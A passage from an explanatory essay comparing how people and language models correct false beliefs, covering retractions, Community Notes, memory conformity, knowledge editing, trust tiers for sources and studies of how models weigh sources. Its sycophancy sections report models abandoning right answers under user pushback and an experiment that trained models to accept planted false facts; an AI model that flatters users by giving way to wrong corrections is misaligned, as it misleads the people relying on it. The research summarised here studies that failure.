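People can also correct one another by arguing. In a well-known reasoning task, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7 and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose A and 4. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil reported that 9 per cent of students solved a task of this kind alone, while 15 of 20 groups solved it. Argument helps here because anyone who sees the answer can demonstrate it to the rest. It would help less with a fact such as Australia's capital, which nobody can work out by reasoning.

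Someone who spreads a falsehood may also lose other people's trust. In experiments with 3,656 people, Sacha Altay, Anne-Sophie Hacquard and Hugo Mercier found that one fake story among real ones reduced trust in a source more than one real story among fake ones increased it. Most participants said they would have to be paid to share a fake story, especially if their reputation was at stake. The risk of losing trust gives people a reason to check a claim before repeating it. However, accountability did not make people better at ignoring false statements in the crime-report experiments by Pantazi's group.

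### Corrections written by a crowd

Community Notes, a feature of the social platform X, lets enrolled users write short notes on posts they consider misleading. A note appears under the post once enough users with different views have rated it helpful. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* reports that users rate notes as more helpful if they cite unbiased sources. Phan Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, list similar schemes that YouTube, Meta and TikTok announced or launched in 2024 and 2025.

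Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, measured how much reposting changed after a post received a note, and subtracted the change over the same period in similar posts without notes. Notes reduced later reposts by 61.2 per cent on average. The reduction grew from 36.3 per cent in the first hour to 67.4 per cent in the twelfth, and was smaller for political posts and posts from accounts with many followers.

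Most notes came too late to have their full effect. Half appeared more than 18.1 hours after the post, while posts took an average of 6.25 hours to receive half of the reposts they got in their first 36 hours. Notes therefore prevented only 14.9 per cent of all reposts in those 36 hours. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes would have prevented 52.3 per cent if every note had appeared two hours after the post. An independent audit, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that notes reduced later reposts by 46.1 per cent and likes by 44.1 per cent.

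A note also nearly doubled the odds that the person who wrote the post would delete it. Some may have done so to protect their reputation, but the data do not show why they deleted their posts or whether they changed their minds. Reposts do not measure belief either. Phan Vu and Saling asked 102 people how likely some false claims about homelessness were to be true. Their average estimate fell from 55.0 to 47.4 per cent after they read a crowd-written note, and from 55.4 to 49.2 per cent after a professional fact-check. The two kinds of correction did not differ reliably. Everyone read a correction, so the fall might be partly due to answering the same question twice.

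### When other people supply the error

Talking to others can also put false details into memory. In *Memory conformity* (2003), Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed the two members of each pair different videos of the same crime, each with some details missing from the other. Some pairs discussed the crime before each person recalled it alone. Of the people in these pairs, 71 per cent reported at least one detail they could only have learned in the discussion. Adults aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than those aged 18 to 30.

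Some witnesses may have known that a detail came from their partner and trusted it anyway, while others may have come to remember seeing it. People are more likely to accept another person's version if that person seems confident or expert, or if disagreeing would be awkward. Recalling an event together can also remove errors. *Recounting a Common Experience* cites studies in which witnesses who did this gave more accurate testimony because they rejected each other's mistakes.

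False details from others reliably make people's reports less accurate. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 people, puts the average effect at 0.735 standard deviations. It also finds that warning people afterwards reduces the effect.

In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, Smołka and Rubínová (2026) tested when such a warning helps. Their 309 participants watched videos of four similar surveillance missions, then heard another agent's partly false account of the first. Some then read a warning that such accounts could contain errors. In a multiple-choice test, the warning reduced the average number of wholly new false details people chose from 0.49 to 0.31 out of two. It had no reliable effect on false details that had really occurred in another mission, and it did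 not help when people had to recall the details themselves.

A warning makes people check the source of a memory more carefully, but this does not help much when several similar events could be the source. A warning can also make people reject accurate details because an unreliable witness mentioned them, which Smołka and Rubínová call the tainted truth effect.

### Four ways of correcting a model

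| Where the correction takes place | Who makes it | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | People who wrote or published the correction | The weights, together with what the model learns from other pages | Until further training weakens it |
| Preference and factuality training | Human raters, or a program that scores answers | The weights, mainly how the model answers | Until further training weakens it |
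| Editing or retraining on a new fact | Developers or researchers | Selected weights, or many of them | Until a later edit or further training disturbs it |
| Conversation | A user, or a document the model reads | The context | While the correction remains in the conversation |

For a language model, the closest match to a person reading a retraction is training on text that contains corrections. Mayne and colleagues' experiments suggest that a denial works much better inside the claim than in a warning before or after it. Retractions are often published in the less effective form, as separate notices, while the original claim remains in the article and in every page that repeated it. If 100 pages repeat the claim and two report its retraction, ordinary training has no rule that makes the two override the 100.

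### Retracted papers

Retracted scientific papers allow a fairly direct comparison between people and models. In 2021 Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and found that only 5.4 per cent mentioned the retraction. Many of the writers had probably never seen the retraction notice, unlike the students in the warehouse experiment, who had read the correction and could recall it.

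In 2025 Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed papers that were retracted or had other serious problems, repeating the request 30 times for each paper. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores. When they asked whether 61 claims from retracted papers were true, the model answered positively about two-thirds of the time.

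These results do not show that models handle retractions much worse than scientists do, because the tasks differ and GPT-4o mini was a small model answering without a search. The scientists' failure may also contribute to the model's, since models learn from articles that cite retracted papers, and few of those articles mention the retraction.

Software can supply a missing retraction notice when a model answers a question. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that Consensus, a research tool that uses language models, cited 18 of 21 retracted papers in one test. After its developers added data on retractions, it cited five. The developers had corrected the external store, so no model needed retraining.

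### Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance

In preference training, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Factuality training instead rewards answers that a person or a program has judged accurate. Both can discourage errors, but the result depends on how the scoring treats "I don't know".

Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess can only help. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, its expected score is

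*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, an error loses three points. A model that is 60 per cent sure should decline, because its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6. At 80 per cent it should answer, because its expected score is 0.2.

Models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates, as OpenAI's published results for two of its models show. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini was right 24 per cent of the time and wrong 75 per cent. A later model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, was right 22 per cent of the time but wrong only 26 per cent, because it declined to answer about half the questions. The models differed in more than their rewards, so rewards may not explain the whole difference.

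Penalizing a model for confident mistakes resembles a person's loss of reputation, since both discourage guessing. But the penalty mainly changes when the model gives a definite answer. Training a model to answer "I don't know" when asked for Australia's capital does not teach it that the capital is Canberra.

### Changing one stored fact

In knowledge editing, developers try to correct a single fact in a model by changing selected weights, as Meng and colleagues did after identifying where models store facts. Suppose Australia moved its capital to Melbourne, and a developer edited a model to say so. The edit should also change the model's answers about where Parliament meets and where foreign ambassadors live, but not its answer about Canberra's population.

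In 2024 Roi Cohen and colleagues used about 5,000 edits to test whether changing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. They found that editing methods often changed the target fact without consistently changing the others. Stating the new fact in the model's context worked better. In 2025 Wanli Yang and colleagues reported that editing was less reliable than earlier tests had suggested, even for the target fact. Editing methods had scored about 96.8 per cent in those tests, which fed the model the correct answer one token at a time as it responded. The methods scored 38.5 per cent when the model had to produce the whole answer itself.

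A model edited to name Melbourne as Australia's capital, but which still places Parliament in Canberra, resembles the students who recalled that the closet was empty and still blamed burning paint for the fumes. Both can repeat the correction but still give answers that depend on the old claim. The causes may differ, because the students lacked another explanation, while an edit changes only some of the weights that contribute to related answers.

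Slocum and colleagues showed in their work on belief depth that retraining a model on many varied documents updates more of a fact's implications. However, this takes thousands of documents, while a person may need one good explanation.

### Correcting a model in conversation

A model that accepts a user's correction may still make the same mistake with the next user. It may also accept a wrong correction, a behavior researchers call sycophancy.

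In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged the answers that versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to questions in mathematics and medicine. The models changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5 per cent of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent. Objections that included citations caused the most changes from right to wrong. These models are old by late 2026, so the figures do not describe current ones.

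In another 2025 study, Kim and Khashabi found that models were more likely to accept a user's counterargument when it came as a reply to their own answer than when they compared the two answers side by side. The argument was the same, so something about being contradicted must have affected the result. People also conform for social reasons, such as protecting a friendship, that a model doesn't have. Training is a more likely cause in models, because raters sometimes prefer agreeable answers to correct ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively agreeable, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

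*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tests a case in which a model should accept what the prompt says. The experimenters trained models on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by a statement of its fact inside a tag. They then put new false facts in the same tag in the prompt. Before this training, an 8-billion-weight model treated the new facts as its own knowledge in 9 per cent of answers to simple questions. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

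In the push-back test, a user first asked whether the false fact was accurate, then objected that reliable sources contradicted it, and finally claimed to have checked authoritative references. The experimenters counted a fact as surviving only if the model affirmed it all three times. The trained model gave way more readily than models trained on thousands of documents about one fact. It gave way most often on facts that contradicted basic knowledge and on events after its training data ended.

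Larger models may treat the tag more as an instruction. A version with 27 billion weights followed the false facts in about 90 per cent of answers, but at most 20 per cent of answers followed them without citing the prompt. Further training made the smaller model mention the prompt less, though it may have learned to omit the source without any stronger belief in the fact.

Holding firm against an objection is useful only if the original claim is true. A model that never gave way would resist the misleading objections Fanous used, but it would also keep every false fact it had learned. To avoid both errors, it would have to judge each objection on its evidence, much as people are supposed to do in an argument.

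### A record of having been wrong

Suppose the pupil tells her class that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a classmate corrects her. She may remember the mistake and the embarrassment, and check next time. Her classmates may also trust her less about geography, which gives her another reason not to repeat the mistake. Even young children trust adults less after hearing them name things wrongly.

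Ordinary models have neither a memory of their past mistakes nor a stake in avoiding new ones. Training can make an error less likely, but it leaves no list of past mistakes in the weights for the model to consult. Developers may keep such a list, and they also bear the loss if customers leave. The closest thing a model has to a stake is the penalty during training, but that ends when training does, whereas the pupil can lose her classmates' trust whenever she speaks.

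Systems with persistent memory could supply part of the record. Without changing the weights, software could save a note that the model had named the wrong capital and load it into later conversations, as it does with notes about a user's family. But such notes usually belong to one user's account, so they would not help the model answer anyone else. Ignoring them would also still have no consequences for the model.

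Persistent memory could also preserve bad corrections. If a model gives way to a user who insists on Sydney and saves that as a fact, the error will return in later conversations. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general increase. To avoid reusing bad corrections, a system would need to record who made each correction and the evidence for it, and check that evidence before using the correction again.

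## Whether sorting sources into a few levels of trust is enough

A system that saves users' corrections has to decide how far to trust the people who make them. A simple method is to assign each source as a whole to a trust tier, one of a few fixed levels of reliability. Tiers are good enough for discarding the worst sources but much less useful for deciding which of two conflicting claims is true, because that decision also depends on the subject, the sources' motives and whether one source copied another. Language models pose a further difficulty because they can often rate a source correctly and still give the rating little weight in their answers.

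### Tier systems in use

British naval intelligence devised a grading system around the time of the Second World War, and NATO countries still use a version of it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the accuracy of its content. If a usually reliable agent sends an improbable report, the grade might be B5. Analysts should choose the letter and the number separately, so that a good source does not make a doubtful report look accurate. They seem to find this hard. Baker, McKendry and Mace reported in 1968 that US Army analysts mostly gave grades in which the letter and number matched, such as B2.

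Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have debated repeatedly. In 2017, they decided that articles should almost never cite the Daily Mail. The editors sometimes give one publisher more than one rating. They rate articles by Forbes staff above those by its outside contributors, and they rate the technology site CNET lower for the period after its owner changed in 2020.

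| System | What it rates | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence grading | The source and the item of information, separately | A to F for the source, 1 to 6 for the item |
| Wikipedia's list of recurring sources | A publication or part of one | Generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated, blacklisted |
| NewsGuard | A news site, on nine criteria such as whether it corrects its errors | A score from 0 to 100, grouped into five levels |
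| Media Bias/Fact Check | A news site's factual reporting | Six levels, from very low to very high |

The main argument for tiers is that they save work. Nobody can check every article on a site, but one rating covers them all. Publishers can also see the reasons for their ratings and dispute them.

In 2023 Hause Lin and colleagues compared six independent sets of expert ratings of news sites, found that they generally correlated highly, and combined them into a single set of scores for 11,520 sites. The ratings are therefore unlikely to be arbitrary, though raters who use similar criteria and read the same fact-checks could share some mistakes.

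### The calculation that tiers approximate

Probability theory gives a standard for how much a report should change a belief. The likelihood ratio of a report is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For *n* independent reports,

posterior odds = prior odds × *LR*₁ × *LR*₂ × … × *LR*ₙ

The prior odds describe how likely the claim seemed before anyone reported it. Reports are "independent" here if one does not make another more or less likely once we know whether the claim is true.

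Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a minister has resigned, which is odds of 1 to 4. A newspaper then reports the resignation. If the newspaper is nine times as likely to report this when the minister has resigned as when the minister has not, the odds become 9 to 4, or a probability of about 69 per cent.

Suppose instead that ten people post the news on social media, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If they all found out separately, the combined ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the probability rises to 94 per cent. Six such posts would outweigh the newspaper. But if the other nine copied the first, the ten posts count as one report, and the probability is 27 per cent.

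Most cases lie somewhere in between. Let *r* be the probability that someone posts the claim if it is true, *f* the probability if it is false, and *c* the probability that a later poster just copies the first. Each later post then has the ratio

(*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*) / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

With *r* = 0.6, *f* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.5, this is 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and the ten posts together bring the probability to about 56 per cent.

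A trust tier is a rough substitute for the likelihood ratio. Every source in the top tier is given a ratio of, say, 9, and every source in a lower tier a ratio of 1.5. Adding more tiers would make these ratios more precise, but it would not help anyone choose between 94 and 27 per cent, because that choice depends on how the posts are related, which ratings of individual sources do not include.

People also often ignore whether sources share an origin. In 2019 Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil reported that people were about as confident in a claim when several articles relied on the same original source as when the articles relied on different ones.

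### What a single level leaves out

A newspaper might be right about politics 95 per cent of the time and about science 70 per cent of the time. If four-fifths of its reports are political, it is right 90 per cent of the time overall. For a yes-or-no question, a source that is right with probability *r* has a likelihood ratio of *r*/(1 − *r*), which is 9 for the newspaper overall, 19 for its political reports and 2.3 for its science reports. If a claim starts at odds of 1 to 4, or 20 per cent, a political report supporting it should raise its probability to 83 per cent and a science report to 37 per cent. A reader who knows only the newspaper's trust level, based on its overall accuracy, would arrive at 69 per cent in both cases.

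The topic can even reverse a ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues point out that in Hovland and Weiss's 1951 experiment, American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They conclude that no ranking of sources is right in every context.

The kind of claim matters as well. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, work out the ratio for a question with four possible answers. If a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, it gives any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − *r*)/3. The likelihood ratio is therefore

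3*r*/(1 − *r*)

A source that is right 60 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 on a yes-or-no question but 4.5 on a question with four options, because a mistaken source is less likely to name any particular wrong answer when there are more of them. On the four-option question, a source that is right 25 per cent of the time has a ratio of 1, so its answer is not evidence for or against any option. If it is right less often than that, its answer is evidence against the option it names. The formula fails when most sources that are wrong make the same mistake, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital.

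A source with a motive may have very different ratios for the two answers it could give to the same question. Suppose a drinks company's spokesman calls a product safe 98 per cent of the time when it is safe and 80 per cent of the time when it is not. His assurance has a ratio of 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, so it is almost no evidence of safety. If he says the product is dangerous, the ratio is 0.20/0.02, or 10. People can adjust for this when they notice the motive, as in the experiments on epistemic vigilance, but a single trust level for the spokesman could not represent both ratios.

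Reliability also changes over time, and a rating can take months or years to catch up. Some sources conflict only because they describe different dates. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cleveland, Wisconsin, whose population differs between documents that describe different years. Choosing the document from the higher tier could give the older figure.

### When a reliable source leaves a false impression

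Most tier systems rate how often a source publishes false statements. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand showed in 2024 how much harm these ratings can miss. They studied 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines shared on Facebook in the United States in early 2021, combining view counts with experiments on how such stories affect people's intention to get vaccinated.

Seeing a story once reduced people's intention to get vaccinated more if fact-checkers had flagged the story as false than if they hadn't. But few people saw the flagged stories. Allen and colleagues estimated that unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines had 46 times as much effect in total as the flagged ones. One of the most widely viewed was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. The headline was accurate and the newspaper is reputable, but many readers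 probably took the story as evidence that the vaccine was dangerous.

A filter based on tiers would keep the *Tribune* article, and so would a check of each statement in it, because the statements are true. Readers are misled by how often such deaths are reported compared with how often they happen, which they can notice only by looking at many articles. The total of 46 is an estimate based on predicting the effect of thousands of stories from experiments on far fewer. The difference is large enough that the conclusion probably does not depend on the exact figure.

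### Estimating reliability from the claims themselves

Computer scientists have developed truth discovery algorithms, which estimate how reliable sources are without outside ratings. A simple version starts by trusting all sources equally and accepts the most common answer to each question. It then scores each source by how many of that source's answers it accepted, gives the votes of higher-scoring sources more weight, and repeats these steps until the answers stop changing.

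Suppose five websites list the capitals of five countries, and sites D and E have copied everything from C.

| Site | Australia | Canada | Brazil | Turkey | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Canberra | Ottawa | Brasília | Ankara | Wellington |
| B | Canberra | Ottawa | Brasília | Istanbul | Wellington |
| C, D and E | Sydney | Toronto | Rio de Janeiro | Ankara | Wellington |

In the first round, Sydney, Toronto and Rio de Janeiro each win by three votes to two. The algorithm then scores C, D and E at 100 per cent, A at 40 per cent and B at 20 per cent, and the wrong answers win by a wider margin in the next round. If the algorithm counted C, D and E as one site, every correct answer would win, and A would score 100 per cent, B 80 and C 40.

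In 2009 Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava proposed a way to detect copying between sources. Their main idea is that shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose two sites are each right 80 per cent of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sites are independent, they give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.004. If one copies the other, the probability is 0.2, which is 50 times as high. The probability that both are right is 0.64 if they are independent and 0.8 if one copies, which is only 1.25 times as high. One shared mistake is therefore about as strong a sign of copying as 17 shared correct answers.

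This works less well for popular mistakes. If nine out of ten people who get Australia's capital wrong say Sydney, two independent sites will often make the same mistake, and the ratio falls from 50 to between 5 and 6. The method is also circular, because the algorithm must identify wrong answers before it can detect shared mistakes. If it starts by treating the majority answers in the table above as correct, it may classify A and B as having copied three mistakes from each other. It needs outside information, such as a few checked answers or dates that show which site published first.

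Google researchers led by Dong tried a similar approach on the web in 2015. Their software extracted 2.8 billion facts and used them to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. A page's score had almost no correlation with its PageRank, the popularity measure on which Google built its search engine. The method also had to separate a page's mistakes from the software's extraction errors.

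Truth discovery improves on a fixed tier because it can score a source separately on each subject and take account of copying. But it needs sources that make many checkable claims about the same things, such as flight times or share prices, and many sites make too few. A source can also build a good record on trivial facts and then lie about an important one. Because the method compares statements, it too would have given the *Tribune* a good score.

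### Which sources models prefer

A language model that searches the web has to deal with the same conflicts while it reads. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models on such conflicts in January 2026. Each model read two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or product, and answered a multiple-choice question about that detail. The experimenters then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

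The models behaved as if they had their own tier system, with government agencies at the top, newspapers next, and individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Repetition overturned this ranking. In one test, a government agency gave one answer and social media users gave another.

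| How the social media answer appeared | Average change in the models' preference | Which source the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 percentage points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 percentage points | Social media |
| One table attributed to two users | 6.2 percentage points | Government |

By the standard of likelihood ratios, a second user who found out independently should add evidence, but a second copy of the same user's table should not. The models did almost the opposite, responding strongly to the extra copy and only weakly to the extra user. This resembles the illusory truth effect in people, though it happens within a single prompt.

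When Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition, repetition had less effect, but in most cases the models still did not return to their original ranking. The researchers had more success when they trained a small model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also told it to consider credibility. This combination reduced the effect of repetition by almost four-fifths, even for types of source not in the training examples.

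The sources a model rates as more credible can also differ from the ones it favours when answering questions. The experimenters directly asked each of the 13 models which source was more credible in 15 pairs of source types. In 38 of these 195 comparisons, the model named one source but had favoured the other when answering questions.

### Reliable sites and popular ones

Most tier systems have to distinguish one news site from another, which is harder than telling a government agency from an anonymous account. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make this distinction. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named news site had given a particular figure, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which the experimenters measured with Lin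 and colleagues' combined scores.

A site's reliability had little effect on how much the models changed their answers. The correlation between reliability and the size of the change was 0.03, compared with 0.07 for popularity. When two sites of different reliability gave a figure that was wrong by the same factor, the models changed their answer more for the more reliable site 51 or 52 per cent of the time, close to chance. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards the true figure, but no better at distinguishing between sites.

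Part of the problem is that the models misjudge the sites. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked for a reliability rating before the second answer, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' scores. The models also do not fully use the ratings they give. The correlation between a model's own rating of a site and the size of the change was 0.46, well below what it would be if the rating alone determined the change. Asking for the rating first raised the correlation between the size of the change and the experts' scores from 0.03 to about 0.09.

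A model might have good reason to ignore the site's name, since a user's statement that a newspaper printed something is only hearsay. For two of the models, the experimenters therefore also said that a web search had confirmed the statement, or presented it as a search result, and the results were similar. The experiment covers only numerical questions, and the invented figures were often two or three times too large or too small, which may have made the figures easier to judge than their source.

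Schuster and colleagues' results are compatible with Ashkinaze's if models distinguish well between broad types of source but poorly between sources of the same type. The tasks also differed. The models in Schuster's study could judge claims only by their sources, because the facts were invented, whereas those in Ashkinaze's could compare the figure with what they already knew.

### The name at the top of the page

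Models that read images sometimes rely heavily on a publisher's name. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, made screenshots of news articles, changing only the newspaper's name at the top. They asked a model with 7 billion weights whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source and compared the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No".

The model's ranking of eight newspapers and broadcasters was close to that of Media Bias/Fact Check, with a correlation of 0.88. It made some mistakes, such as ranking the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while the professional ratings have them the other way round. The model produced much the same order when given only the logo, without a readable name.

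Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One named its sources and cited public records, and the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The masthead had about 1.8 times as much influence on the model's answer as the quality of the sourcing. The model's probability of answering "Yes" was about 83 per cent for a badly sourced article under a respected masthead and about 27 per cent for a well-sourced one under a tabloid masthead.

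However, the question was about the news source, and the masthead is good evidence about that. A careful human reader might also call the BBC trustworthy after reading one weak article under its name. The experiment would show more about misplaced trust if the model had been asked whether the article's claims were true. When Liao and Cao asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answers depended on the content and almost not at all on the masthead. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence also removed 89 per cent of the masthead's advantage.

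The ratio of 1.8 comes from one model. Across seven models it ranged from 0.44 to 3.44, so in some of them the content mattered more. The author's name and the page layout mostly had less influence than the content. The models had therefore mainly learned to rate publishers, and made little use of other signs of quality that people rely on.

### Advice from a dog

Another way to test a model is to tell it how reliable a source is, so that it does not have to know anything about the source. Guo and colleagues did this in 2026 with small models of about 2 to 3 billion weights. They added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a particular answer was right. They had the models reason about each question hundreds of times to see how much the sentence changed their answers.

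The measure was the change in the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the model chose the suggested answer. A report should change the log-odds by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In two of the models, Qwen and Gemma, the dog's opinion raised the log-odds by at least 2, and an increase of 2 is correct for evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7.4. Both models therefore treated the dog as nearly as informative as the newspaper in the minister example. The dog and the friend had about the same influence, and the professor had more.

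In a further test, the prompt included the source's accuracy rate, *r*. Guo and colleagues compared the result with the formula 3*r*/(1 − *r*).

| Stated reliability of the source | Correct change in log-odds | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Right 25 per cent of the time, which is chance | 0 | Moved towards the suggested answer |
| Never right | Rules the answer out | Moved towards the suggested answer |
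| Right 95 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent | An increase of 5.89 | An increase of 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma |

Both models shifted slightly towards an answer even when it came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The shift was 0.44, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Warnings not to trust a quoted passage reduced its influence but did not remove it.

The models did move away from an answer when the professor said it was wrong, so they can use explicit negative evidence. They seem to have trouble inferring that advice from a bad source is negative evidence. Guo and colleagues suggest that training that rewards a model for agreeing with users could produce this behaviour, and they reproduced it in a very small model trained that way. They could not test larger models because the method requires many repetitions. A model with hundreds of billions of weights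 may handle these statements much better.

### Knowing the tier and using it

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, come closest to testing a tier system. They sorted sources into three categories: trustworthy ones such as encyclopaedias, potentially trustworthy ones such as forums, and untrustworthy ones such as fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy texts. They generated documents in the style of each source, attached its web address, and told the models to disregard sources that were not trustworthy. All the models could correctly identify which sources were better.

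Whether they used this knowledge depended on the task. When a trustworthy document and an untrustworthy one gave different answers, the share of cases in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave the wrong answer or none was usually below 10 per cent. When the only document with an answer was untrustworthy, the model should have said that it did not know, but o3 repeated the document's answer in more than 99 per cent of cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on this test, but it still repeated the document's answer in 37 to 71 per cent of cases.

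The models were therefore quite good at choosing the better of two sources but bad at rejecting a source below the required standard. A person who applies a tier system needs to do both.

Models failed differently when writing summaries. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. The model seems to have lost track of the warning as it wrote, somewhat like a person who remembers a claim but forgets why she doubted it. These models are more than a year old, and reasoning models did better than others in all three tasks, so newer models are probably better.

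In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial webs with a total of 15,476 articles and let six models search them without limit. In half the trials, the first search result was a plausible article with false information, which other articles contradicted. With this article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent. It made about the same number of searches and page visits in both conditions (6.5 and 6.6 on average), so the contradictions did not lead it to look further. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers.

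People who used the same search tool were right 98 per cent of the time without the false article and 93 per cent with it. The sample was small and came from one of the four webs, and the experimenters had told the participants that the web was artificial, which may have made them more careful. Still, their accuracy shows that the articles contained enough information to find the right answer.

Shah and Ozgur gave their websites either low or high credibility, leaving out a middle level because models in early trials had trouble telling it from the other two. If models cannot recognise a middle level from the articles themselves, someone would need to label it for them.

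### Using tiers to filter text

Tiers are easiest to defend as a filter on training text. A filter only keeps or removes each source, so it does not need an exact likelihood ratio. Suppose ten pages give Canberra as Australia's capital and two give Sydney. If removing the lowest tier eliminates both wrong pages and three correct ones, the remaining seven are all correct. Losing the three correct pages hardly matters, because the other seven contain the same fact.

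Excluding low-rated sites does more harm when a fact appears on few pages. A little-known forum may have the only description of a fault in an old machine, and a model that never sees the forum cannot learn about the fault. Low-rated sites may also be the main source of writing by groups that established institutions overlook. Schuster and colleagues make a similar point about relying on institutions, which can come to serve the interests they should regulate.

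A tier filter would improve on quality filters that reward polished writing, because its ratings depend partly on whether a site corrects its errors. It would have no effect on accurate stories that mislead, or on mistakes in highly rated sources.

### Using tiers as labels in training

A developer could instead keep most sources and put each one's tier in front of its text. Tiers based on accuracy should partly predict which text is true. If implicit meta-learning works with these tiers as it did with artificial tags, the model could therefore learn more from the better sources.

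That effect was small, however, and a model that relied on the label more than on the facts, as happened in one of those experiments, would more readily absorb the mistakes of good sources. Labels also don't correct for copying, so a top-tier agency's mistake would still count again each time another newspaper repeated it in its own words.

A label with only a few levels may also be too coarse to be useful. The three-value quality score, for example, was too coarse to be useful for speeding up training. Labels could reasonably also include the subject, date and original source, which would supply some of the information that a level alone leaves out.

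### Using tiers to settle conflicts

Tiers work least well as a rule for deciding between conflicting claims. In the earlier example, the prior odds that the minister had resigned were 1 to 4. If the newspaper reports the resignation but ten people post that it has not happened, each independent post divides the odds of a resignation by 1.5. If all ten posts are independent, the probability that the minister has resigned is about 4 per cent. If nine are copies of the tenth, it is 60 per cent. A rule of always believing the higher-tier source would accept the newspaper's report in both cases.

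The opposite rule, counting documents, fails for the same reason. Liu and colleagues' ConflictScore measures how well an answer deals with conflicting evidence. It splits the answer into separate claims and checks whether each document supports or contradicts each claim. For a claim with *s* supporting and *d* contradicting documents, the degree of conflict is *d*/(*s* + *d*). This is better than the common practice of accepting a claim if any document supports it, because it reveals the disagreement. But if nine documents support a claim and one independent report contradicts it, the score is 0.1 whether the nine are independent articles or copies of the same one.

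Reporting the disagreement may often be the best a model can do, but models do not do it reliably. Liu and colleagues asked three models 100 questions on which the documents disagreed. For about half the claims in the models' answers, some documents supported the claim and others contradicted it. Telling the models to give a balanced answer made little difference.

A tier is more useful as a first estimate that later evidence can change. Suppose a system treats a top-tier newspaper as if it had already been right in 18 out of 20 checked reports. If someone then checks ten of its science reports and finds that five are right, the estimate for science becomes

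(18 + 5) / (20 + 10) = 77 per cent

and the likelihood ratio for a yes-or-no question falls from 9 to 3.3. The system can keep such an estimate for each subject and give recent reports more weight. It still has to find out who copied whom, which requires tracing each report back to where it began.

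## Arguments that the difference is one of kind, and the replies

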